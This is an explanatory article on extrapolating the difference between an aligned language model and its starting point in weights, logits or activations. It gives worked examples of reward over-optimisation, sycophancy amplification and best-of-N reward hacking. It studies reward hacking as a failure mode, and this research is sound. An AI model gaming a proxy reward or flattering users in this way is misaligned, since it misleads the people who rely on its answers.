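# Amplifying the difference between an aligned model and its starting point: when more helps and when it overshoots

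## Three places to amplify an alignment difference

Alignment training is the late stage of building a language model in which developers adjust it to give more helpful and honest answers and to be more careful with dangerous requests. The copies of the model from before and after this stage both consist of numbers, so a researcher can subtract the earlier copy from the later one to get the alignment difference. Adding this difference once to the earlier copy gives back the aligned model. Adding it one and a half times, or five times, gives a model that nobody trained, which can be better than the aligned model but can also write nonsense.

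Researchers have multiplied the differences between an aligned model's weights or output scores and those of its starting point, and have done something closely related with internal activations. The three operations have similar formulas but act at different points in the computation.

### From weights to a sampled word

A language model is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are called weights. Even a fairly small model has several billion of them. Training changes the weights, which then stay fixed during ordinary use. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

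Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model turns each incoming token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Each layer uses that vector to compute an update, then adds the update to the vector. The running total is the residual stream, written *h*, and the numbers in it are activations. Unlike the weights, the activations change with each text.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This produces one score per token. The scores are the logits, written *z*, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

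p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A program then draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7, whatever the other logits are.

### What alignment training changes

A model trained only on web text continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Developers usually begin to fix this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example answers to make similar answers more probable. The SFT model is usually the starting model for what follows.

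The next stage is training on preferences, in which people or another AI system compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict these judgements by giving each answer a score, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

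Left to chase reward alone, a model would drift towards whatever text the reward model overrates. The standard objective therefore charges a price for distance from the starting model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, write it as

maximise: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training and π₀ the starting model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, one samples responses from π and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that π gives each response and the probability that π₀ gives it. It is zero when the two models agree. A large β holds the model close to its start, and a small one lets it exploit flaws in the reward.

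The KL penalty also gives a reason to amplify, because it makes the aligned model a compromise between earning more reward and staying close to the starting model. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) conjecture that training often stops short of the best point in the direction it was heading, partly because of this penalty and partly because the reward signal is sparse. If they are right, amplification can move the model further in that direction without more training.

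### The three operations

Let θ₀ be the weights of the starting model and θ₁ those of the aligned model. Amplification in the weights is

θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀)

where the multiple λ is the number of times one adds the alignment difference. At λ = 0 this is the starting model, and at λ = 1 the aligned one. Zheng and colleagues call their version ExPO, and they later published the work as *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025). The arithmetic happens once. It leaves a single new model that costs no more to run than the old one.

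Amplification in the logits has the same form:

z₀ + λ(z₁ − z₀)

Logit extrapolation runs both models at every token. Each computes logits for the text so far, and a program combines the two sets, samples a token and adds it to the text for the next step. Liu and colleagues, who use this method, note that it doubles the time and memory needed. They derive the formula from the KL penalty, so a higher λ approximates a model trained with a smaller penalty weight β. Weight and logit extrapolation both use only the two endpoints, so they capture a fixed displacement but not the path training took, as *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) points out.

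In the activations the usual operation is steering:

h + s·v

A researcher picks a layer and adds a fixed vector *v*, multiplied by a strength *s*, to the residual stream there while the model runs, without changing the weights. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) build *v* with the common difference-of-means method. They average the residual stream over 500 responses that show a trait and over 500 that do not, then take the difference.

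A vector made like this is the difference between one model's activations on two sets of texts, not between an aligned model and its starting model. Running the same text through both models and taking h₁ − h₀ would give a true alignment difference, but researchers who use steering rarely do this. Steering still belongs in the comparison because it raises the same question of how much to amplify, and because a weight change also affects the output through the activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) describes fine-tuning as replacing a weight matrix W with W + δW, and steering as replacing an activation h with h + δh. If a layer receives an input x, the changed weights give Wx + δW·x, so a fixed weight change shifts the activations in a way that depends on the input, whereas a plain steering vector adds the same shift for every input.

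As a toy example of the logit formula, suppose a user shares a poem and the reply begins "This poem is". The next token can only be "fine", "good" or "brilliant". The starting model gives these tokens logits of 2, 2 and 0. The aligned model, which has been trained to be polite, gives them 1.5, 2.5 and 1. The alignment difference is therefore −0.5, +0.5 and +1.

| Multiple λ | "fine" | "good" | "brilliant" |
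|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 1 (aligned model) | 23% | 63% | 14% |
| 2 | 9% | 67% | 24% |
| 5 | under 1% | 38% | 62% |
| 10 | under 1% | 5% | 95% |

Each logit changes linearly with λ, but the probability of "good" rises and then falls sharply. The model's output is polite at λ = 1, but by λ = 10 it describes nearly every poem as brilliant.

Multiples between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two models. Zheng and colleagues find that blending the weights of an SFT model and the aligned model trained from it usually gives performance between the two. Multiples above 1 extrapolate past the aligned model, with no trained model on the far side to limit how bad the result can be.

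### Converting one paper's dose into another's

Some papers report the multiple λ, and others report the extra dose α, the amount added beyond the aligned model, so α = λ − 1. For example, an extra dose of 0.3 in the weights is a multiple of 1.3, and a multiple of 5 in the logits is an extra dose of 4.

Papers use the same letters for different quantities. Zheng and colleagues use α for the extra dose. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, extrapolate from two saved checkpoints of a training run that rewards answers a program can verify. They use α for logits and β for weights, and both are full multiples. Their β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use α for the strength of a steering vector. Their *s*, which they also call a steering strength, multiplies a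 learned weight change, so it is a λ.

| Work | Where | Values in the paper's own notation | Multiple λ | Extra dose α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | weights | α = 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | logits | λ = 2, 5, 10 | 2, 5, 10 | 1, 4, 9 |
| Wang and colleagues | weights | β = 3 (predicting step 900 from steps 0 and 300) | 3 | 2 |
| Kunda and colleagues | weights | s = 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 |

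Even after converting to a common notation, the same multiple can produce quite different text from the same pair of models depending on whether it is applied to the weights or the logits. A doubled weight difference passes through every nonlinear layer of the network, while a doubled logit difference passes only through the softmax.

Steering strength cannot be converted at all. Doubling the length of *v* and halving *s* leaves the intervention unchanged, so *s* is meaningless without the length of *v*. Its effect also depends on the layer, since the same push is large relative to a short residual stream vector and small relative to a long one. A difference of means gives a partial reference point, because *s* = 1 covers the distance from the average text without the trait to the average text with it. But this distance depends on the texts used to build the vector, so 1 is not necessarily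 the right amount for a new prompt. The reference point is also lost if the researcher rescales the vector to a standard length.

The best steering strength varies widely between methods. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared many methods at one layer of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, and chose the strength with the best overall score for each method. That strength was 0.8 for a difference of means and 14.0 for RePS, which learns its intervention from preferences. Even for a single method, the best strength may depend on the concept. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), which takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting activations into separate features), tests twelve strengths from 0.2 to 20 and selects the best one for each concept.

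### What "more" might improve

A quantity is monotone in the dose if it never reverses direction as the dose grows. Whether amplification is monotone depends on the quantity being measured, and people who disagree about it are often measuring different quantities.

The narrowest candidate is the target score, which measures the trait being amplified. It might be a judge's rating of warmth for the poem reply, and it is often a reward model's output for an aligned model.

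Utility, meaning whether the text is coherent, on topic and does the task, needs its own score, separate from the trait's. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, rates fluency separately because a model can otherwise score well with fragments that relate to the concept and the instruction but make no sense to a reader. *AxBench* also tested a single combined rating, but the judging model tended to overlook a missing concept if the response followed the instruction. *Steerable by Design* (2026) also separates these scores, using the concept score to measure steering and the fluency and instruction-following scores to measure any loss of utility.

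Overall quality is what a user would actually want from the answer. Following *AxBench*, Yang and colleagues approximate it with the harmonic mean of three scores, each from 0 to 2, for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The result is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A relevant, fluent response that shows the trait only partly (1, 2, 2) scores 1.5. If amplification strengthens the trait but lowers fluency by one point (2, 2, 1), the result is still 1.5. If further amplification reduces fluency to zero, the result is zero. The dose that scores highest therefore depends partly on the formula, and a developer who cared more about fluency would choose a lower one.

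The formula can also reward a worse answer, as the poem example shows. "This poem is brilliant" is fluent, relevant and very warm, so it would get full marks for both utility and the target score, but it would leave a user who wanted an honest opinion worse off. Direct preference comparisons can catch this failure, though they have their own biases. Zheng and colleagues note that automatic judges tend to favour longer answers.

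Overshoot means using a λ above the value that gives the highest overall quality, even if the target score is still rising. Extrapolating beyond λ = 1 does not always overshoot, since a cautiously trained model may improve up to λ = 1.5. A model that training has already pushed too far overshoots at λ = 1 and can be corrected by interpolating back towards the starting model.

### Why people expect a straight line

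One common reason to expect stronger steering to have more effect is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. If politeness is a direction, then moving further along it should bring more politeness. But the hypothesis doesn't establish how far along the direction this holds, and the evidence for it comes from activations that ordinary text produces. At a high steering strength, *h* + *s·v* may lie well outside that range, where the later layers have had no training. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steer towards sycophancy at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens include "brilliant", "admiring" and "impeccable". The direction still corresponds to sycophancy at that strength, but a model that mostly produces those words is not much use for conversation.

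The other reason is calculus. Let Ω(θ) stand for how well a model with weights θ is aligned. Zheng and colleagues write Δθ for θ₁ − θ₀ and use the first-order approximation

Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α∇Ω(θ₁)·Δθ

If alignment is still improving along Δθ when training stops, the last term is positive and adding a little more of the difference helps. The paper states that the added step αΔθ must be small compared with the weights. Even that may not be enough, because the accuracy of the approximation depends on how sharply Ω curves along Δθ, and Ω can curve sharply even within a step that is tiny compared with the weights.

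Kunda and colleagues put a bound on the error for a related case, in which they replace a weight change with its first-order effect on the activations. With the curvature held fixed, the bound grows with the square of the strength: double the dose and the permitted error quadruples, and at ten times the dose it is a hundred times as large. The squared term is easy to see in a single layer. If the weights and the input both shift in proportion to a dose t, the output is

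(W + tΔW)(x + tΔx) = Wx + t(ΔW·x + W·Δx) + t²ΔW·Δx

This expansion comes from Wang and colleagues, who find the t² term negligible in the training runs they measured. Most weights and output log-probabilities in those runs changed almost linearly with time. But when they extrapolated the weights linearly, well beyond the checkpoints they started from, accuracy on competition mathematics rose to a peak and then fell.

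## What must keep rising and what can peak

For a single choice from a fixed list of responses, algebra gives the effect of any dose exactly, with no need for a small-step approximation. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so adding a multiple of a logit difference multiplies probabilities. Write p₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to response *y*, and p₁(y) for the aligned model's probability. The implied reward is the logarithm of their ratio:

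r(y) = log( p₁(y) / p₀(y) )

It is positive for responses that training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. Amplifying by λ gives

p_λ(y) = p₀(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / Z(λ)

where Z(λ) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting.

### The one average that cannot fall

Let m(λ) be the average implied reward of responses sampled from p_λ. The logarithm of a response's probability is log p₀(y) + λ r(y) − log Z(λ), and the derivative of log Z(λ) is m(λ). Each probability therefore changes at the rate

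dp_λ(y)/dλ = p_λ(y) · (r(y) − m(λ))

Multiplying by r(y) and summing over the responses gives the rate of change of the average itself:

dm/dλ = Σ p_λ(y) · r(y) · (r(y) − m(λ)) = Var(r)

A variance is never negative, so the average implied reward never falls. It is flat only if all the responses have the same implied reward. The total gain is the variance added up as the strength increases. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *BRAT* to analyse training that reuses the same sampled responses several times. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) derives the same result for diffusion models, whose average reward approaches the highest attainable value as the strength grows without limit.

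Individual responses have no such guarantee. A response gains probability while its implied reward is above the current average and loses it afterwards. Since the average climbs towards the top score, it eventually overtakes every response except the top-scoring ones. A response that starts above the average rises, peaks at the dose where m(λ) = r(y), and then shrinks towards zero. One that starts below the average only shrinks. In the poem example, "good" has a logit difference of +0.5, and its probability peaks at a λ of about 1.8, where the average logit difference reaches 0.5. (Tokens can show a similar bump under activation steering.)

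The same calculation works for any other property of a response, such as its true value v(y) to the user. The average of v changes at a rate equal to the covariance of v and r under p_λ. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, uses this to show how a proxy score can rise while the true value falls. The proxy rises because its variance is positive, and the true value falls if its covariance with the proxy is negative. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the total change in a trait between 0 and λ equals the trait's covariance with exp(λ r) under the starting model, divided by Z(λ). So one could in principle predict how sycophantic an amplified model would be from samples of the starting model alone, though at high λ the estimate would depend on responses too rare to appear in the sample.

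### Why an aligned model has this form

Any two models that give every response some probability have an implied reward. What ties it to the reward used in training is the KL penalty. Let R(y) be the training reward and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the standard objective and rearranging gives, for any candidate model π,

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

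The term β log Z does not depend on π. The KL divergence on the right is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a self-contained proof that relies only on this property of KL divergence.

A perfectly trained model is therefore the starting model reweighted by exp(R/β). Its implied reward is R/β − log Z. The log Z term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the probabilities are normalised. Amplifying by λ then gives weights of exp(λR/β), which is the optimum for a penalty of β/λ. For a model perfectly trained with β = 0.1, setting λ = 2 gives the same result as perfect training with β = 0.05.

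Liu and colleagues prove this identity for the probabilities of complete responses. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, so they approximate by mixing logits token by token and compare the results with retrained models. The exact method would have to weight each token by all the continuations it could lead to.

By this identity, extrapolating to λ = 2 gives the same result as using a weaker penalty. Amplification therefore removes some of the penalty's protection against flaws in the reward.

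### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is a complete answer with a true value of 1, B is a polished half-answer worth 0.5, and C is useless. Training over-rewards B. It multiplies A's probability by 1.2, B's by 3 and C's by 0.25, so their implied rewards are 0.18, 1.10 and −1.39.

| λ | A | B | C | Average implied reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
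| 0 | 50% | 10% | 40% | −0.35 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 58% | 35% | 7% | 0.39 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 44% | 55% | under 2% | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5% | 95% | under 1% | 1.05 | 0.52 |

The probability of the best answer, A, peaks at λ ≈ 0.8, below the aligned model's λ. The true value keeps rising until λ ≈ 1.2 because B is still replacing the worse answer, C. After that, little of C is left and B mostly replaces A, so the true value falls. Beyond λ ≈ 4.2 the amplified model is worse than the starting model, and in the limit it always answers B, for a true value of 0.5.

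By ordinary standards, training did no harm here. It raised the true value from 0.55 to 0.75 and ranked both acceptable answers, A and B, above the useless one, C. But it ranked B above A, which is the better answer, and a large λ amplifies that small error until the model almost always chooses B. If training had ranked A first, B second and C last, the true value would have kept rising towards 1 as λ increased.

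### From implied reward to quality

To conclude that amplification improves a model, we must assume that the implied reward matches what developers trained for, that it tracks true quality, and that it still does so among responses the starting model rarely produces.

The implied reward matches the training reward exactly only at the optimum. Amplification raises the average implied reward whatever the aligned model learned, even if the "aligned" model were a randomly damaged copy of the starting one. Real training also generalises from a limited sample of responses. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect on 128 mathematics problems with three base models. They computed an update from 16 responses per problem, then compared the change in each response's log-probability with its reward. The cosine similarity between the two was nearly nine times lower on 48 fresh responses to the same problems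 than on the 16 that produced the update. It was still well above chance, so the update carried some reward signal that transferred, along with a much larger part that fitted the particular sample. A full alignment run averages over many such batches, which should cancel some of the noise, but amplification multiplies whatever noise remains.

A score can be inaccurate and still track true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It ranks responses exactly as the true reward does, so optimising it causes no decline. More generally, tilting cannot lower the true value if responses with a higher implied reward are, on average, at least as good as those with a lower one.

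The best direct test of the ranking is in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained implied rewards and ordinary reward models from the same six language models, with the same preference data and loss function. The implied rewards ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately than the ordinary reward models did, but they did about as well or better when the topic changed to mathematics or code. The researchers argue that this is because an implied reward depends heavily on the particular tokens, so raising it for one response may not raise it for another that means the same thing, and may even lower it. An earlier comparison, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), found that the implied reward consistently did worse.

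Another result from Razin and colleagues favours amplification. They trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the model's implied reward was higher for the valid route than for an invalid one 99.3% of the time, yet the model could not write a single valid route. The implied reward can therefore separate correct from incorrect responses even when the model rarely produces correct ones. If every correct response has an implied reward at least 1 higher than every incorrect one, each unit of λ multiplies the odds of a correct response by at least 2.7. A model that starts at odds of one in a million then reaches even odds by λ ≈ 14.

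The weakest premise is the last, that the tracking holds far from the data. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show why with a deliberately simple model. The starting model writes a bad response with probability ε, and a judge overrates bad responses, scoring them above good ones by a margin γ. Tilting by λ times the judge's score gives

odds of a bad response = ε/(1 − ε) · exp(λγ)

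With ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, a developer who checks a hundred ordinary outputs will find about one on which the judge is wrong. But about 7% of outputs are bad at λ = 2, and half are bad at λ = 4.6. If there are many distinct bad responses, finding them by having experts label more ordinary outputs takes on the order of 1/ε times as many labels as sampling from a distribution designed to cover what optimisation might favour. In the paper's experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the judge with samples from the starting model left the problem in place, while using samples from the wider distribution reduced it.

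*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests the same premise by subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that looks unusual to the reward model. Without the penalty, results from picking the best-scoring of N samples rose and then fell as N grew. With the penalty, they kept improving, which suggests that unusual responses with inflated scores caused the fall.

### Over-optimising a reward model

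Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised language models against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with the gold model. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score.

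With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the extra dose and the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it also fit later results for up to 60,000.

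Exponential tilting explains why the square root is a natural scale. Near the starting model, a dose λ raises the average score by λσ², where σ² is the variance of the score, and produces a KL divergence of λ²σ²/2. The gain is therefore σ times the square root of twice the KL divergence, which is linear in *d*. The second term in each formula is the amount by which the gold score falls below such a line.

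Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds more widely, using amplification to reduce the penalty moves a model along the same curve as longer training, with the same peak.

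The pattern does not depend on using GPT-3 models, as these experiments did, or on having a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to results from DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula fits much better than a quadratic in the KL divergence but no better than a quadratic in *d*, so these results provide little support for the logarithm itself.

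Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, current proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested both best-of-n and exponential tilting. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K the KL divergence the developer allows. Past K ≈ log M, moving further from the starting model gains nothing and risks a decline. The safe distance therefore grows with the data, but very slowly: ten times as many comparisons buy about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. The dose grows more slowly still, since K rises with the square of λ at small doses.

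### When there is exactly one peak

A peak is easiest to find if there is only one, because a developer can increase the amplification until quality drops and stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as amplification increases. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem covers best-of-n, exponential tilting and best-of-Poisson, a variant that draws a random number of samples and closely approximates tilting.

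The theorem is too broad as stated. Its proof relies on a rule about how often an average can change sign, but applies it to a function that changes with the dose, λ. For example, four responses could have proxy scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, true values 0, 1, 0 and 1, and starting probabilities in the ratio 1,000,000 : 100,000 : 1,000 : 1. Increasing λ moves the probability up the list one response at a time. The average true value is 0.09 at λ = 0, 0.61 at 3.5, 0.39 at 5.8 and 0.75 at 8, so it changes direction twice.

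Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, supply the missing condition for best-of-N. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at rank *u* of the proxy score, where *u* runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The expected quality of the selected response is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

As N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1. Gui and colleagues prove that V cannot have more turning points than Q. If quality always rises with the proxy's ranking, drawing more samples never lowers average quality. If quality rises up to some rank and then falls, V has a single peak.

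A similar argument works for tilting. For any level c, the average true value is above c exactly when the sum of p₀(y) · (v(y) − c) · exp(λ r(y)) is positive. By a version of Descartes' rule of signs, this sum changes sign as λ increases no more often than v(y) − c does when the responses are listed in order of implied reward. If v rises and then falls along that list, the average cannot climb above any level twice, so it can have only one peak. In the three-response example, the order is C, A, B and the true values are 0, 1 and 0.5, so the peak at 1.2 is the only one.

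This holds for each prompt separately. Different prompts peak at different doses, so under tilting their average can have several peaks. Best-of-N avoids this because its weights depend only on rank and are the same for every prompt.

Whether Q turns down at all depends on the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues had already noted that if the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score keeps rising, only more slowly than the proxy. Gui and colleagues extend this to other kinds of noise, assuming that true quality has an upper limit:

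| Error in the proxy score | Best-of-N quality as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | keeps rising to the maximum |
| Laplace (a heavier, exponential tail) | rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's *t* | eventually returns to the starting average |
| Normal, but largest for the worst responses | can end below the starting average |

With heavy tails, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality, so it provides almost no information about the response. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that when both quality and error have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. This cannot hold for best-of-N quality in general, because in the last row of the table the error is normally distributed and selection can still do worse than choosing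 at random.

For questions with right and wrong answers, the condition is simple. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) assumes that correct and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. Accuracy rises and then falls if correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

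n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

When the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5 and about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25.

Under the same assumptions, tilting by the score adds λ(μ_c − μ_w) − λ²(σ_w² − σ_c²)/2 to the log-odds of a correct answer. This is a parabola with its peak at

λ* = (μ_c − μ_w) / (σ_w² − σ_c²)

If the means differ by 1 and the variances by 0.5, the best multiple, λ*, is 2, and the gain is gone by λ = 4. If the variances differ by more than the means, λ* is below 1 and the aligned model has already overshot. The formula uses the implied reward as the score, so a developer with a set of answers marked right or wrong could estimate λ* from the two models' log-probabilities. The formula is only a rough guide, because real scores are not exactly normal and extreme scores matter most when λ is large.

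Gui and colleagues found that real reward models produced a peak in few of the cases they tested. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt, the few failures were all in code generation. In a larger test with 256 answers per problem, one reward model failed on competition mathematics when given only the answers. Its best N dropped from 64 to 4, and accuracy at 256 was six percentage points below the peak. Replacing the missing question with a placeholder removed the failure, so an unfamiliar input format seems a likelier cause than the missing information. But a curve that rises up to 256 samples may still fall later, because a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until N approaches 1,000.

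Robot control also shows a peak as selection gets stronger. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) draws 75 candidate actions and chooses among them with probabilities that grow exponentially with a verifier's score. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Moderate selection strengths raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points. A very low strength lost most of that gain, and always taking the top-scoring action let through actions that the verifier had overestimated. No single strength was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations under every type of verifier error.

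## Amplifying the difference in logits

Exponential tilting applies to complete responses, but in practice researchers apply the formula one token at a time. Liu and colleagues call this decoding-time realignment (DeRa). They ran an early systematic test of multiples above 1, and for several tasks they checked the results by retraining models at the matching penalties.

### One token at a time

The program combines the two models' logits at each token, so both models always receive the same text, including tokens that neither was likely to generate. After one odd token at high λ, the program therefore computes the next difference in a context unfamiliar to both models.

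Multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps gives the probability of a whole response:

p₀(y) · (p₁(y)/p₀(y))^λ / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Exact tilting has the same numerator but divides by one Z for all responses to the prompt. Amplifying the logits instead divides by a Z_t at each step t, which makes the next-token probabilities add up to 1 and so depends on the text so far. At λ = 0 and λ = 1, every Z_t equals 1 and the two methods agree. Above λ = 1, Z_t is at least 1, and it is larger where the two models disagree more. Dividing by it therefore penalises responses that pass through the points where training changed the model most.

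A small example shows how much the methods can differ. Suppose a reply opens with either "Sorry" or "Sure". Both models finish the reply identically after "Sorry", but "Sure" can lead to a good ending or a bad one. The starting model picks each opening half the time and, after "Sure", each ending half the time. The aligned model says "Sorry" 60% of the time, but after "Sure" it picks the good ending 90% of the time. Training has therefore raised the probability of "Sure" with the good ending from 25% to 36%, a factor of 1.44, and that of "Sorry" from 50% to 60%, a factor of 1.2, so "Sure" with the good ending has the highest implied reward.

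| λ | Good answer, exact tilting | Good answer, token by token | Average implied reward, exact | Average implied reward, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 42% | 30% | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 55% | 12% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 76% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.19 |

At the first step "Sorry" has the larger ratio, and token-by-token amplification ignores the good answer that could follow "Sure". It therefore makes this model refuse nearly always, even though training favoured the good answer. The average implied reward also peaks, at a λ of about 2. So the guarantee that this average never falls as λ increases holds for whole-response tilting and for each single choice of token, but not for complete responses generated token by token.

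### Where quality turned

Liu and colleagues began with a reward they could write down exactly. They fine-tuned a small model to summarise articles, then trained it with a reward of 0 for any summary with a length between 40 and 50 and −1 for any other. A model could get the maximum reward by copying the article and stopping at the right length. As λ rose, the amplified model got more reward, and its summaries had much the same spread of lengths as those of models retrained with weaker penalties. But Google's PaLM 2, as judge, preferred the amplified summaries to the starting model's less and less often. The retrained models' summaries also fared worse as the penalty weakened.

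For the second task, Liu and colleagues trained a larger model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to human preferences and a penalty of β = 0.1. They tried λ = 0.5, 0.67, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which correspond to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2 chose the better of two summaries, shown in random order, for each of 1,000 posts. Some values of λ above 1 beat the aligned model, and retraining with the weaker penalties confirmed the gain, so the original penalty had been too strong.

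When they aligned a model for the same task with DPO, also at β = 0.1, the better summaries came instead from λ below 1. The same nominal penalty had left the first model short of its best point and pushed the DPO model past it, so a λ that works for one aligned model is a poor guide to the right λ for another, even on the same task.

How well amplification imitates retraining depends on the measure. PaLM 2 rated the amplified and retrained models similarly even above λ = 1. Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model gave the human-preferred summary in a pair a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. On that measure, the models agreed at small λ but differed more as λ grew. A developer can therefore use amplification to find a promising penalty, but the amplified model at λ = 10 may differ from the one that retraining would have produced.

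The third task was to rewrite a list of arguments for and against something as natural prose without adding any new claims. The reward model was a classifier for invented content. On held-out examples, it would rank a faithful rewrite above an unfaithful one about 98.6% of the time. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, about student debt, the model at λ = 0.011 adds a claim about low-income borrowers not in the list. At λ = 2 it presents only the two arguments it was given. At λ = 5 it copies both arguments word for word, with stray numbers and fragments of code between them. Verbatim copying cannot add a claim, so it satisfies the classifier, but it does not produce the natural prose requested. This is one example rather than a measured curve, and the reinforcement learning used only 60 training prompts.

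The last test used Zephyr-7B, a public chat model trained with DPO, on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. Liu and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The score was roughly at its highest at λ = 1 and nearly as high at 0.5. They then retrained the model with the penalty corresponding to λ = 0.5. The retrained model scored slightly lower on MT-Bench, 7.23 against the original's 7.37, but it kept more of the starting model's skill at school mathematics and had a higher average on six other benchmarks.

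| Task | Multiples tried | Where quality was best |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, length reward | varied | lowest multiples; it fell as the reward rose |
| Reddit summaries, reinforcement learning | 0.5 to 10 | above 1 |
| Reddit summaries, DPO | varied | below 1 |
| Rewriting arguments | 0.011 to 10 | 2 in the printed example, broken by 5 |
| MT-Bench, Zephyr-7B | 0 to 2 | about 1, nearly flat from 0.5 |

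An example from Zephyr also shows what failure looks like. Asked how to make a fake credit card, the starting model gives instructions. At λ = 1/6, the reply expresses disapproval but still offers an overview, and at λ = 1 it warns the user against it. At λ = 10, the warning is even sterner, but words run together and capital letters appear at random.

### The same method for images

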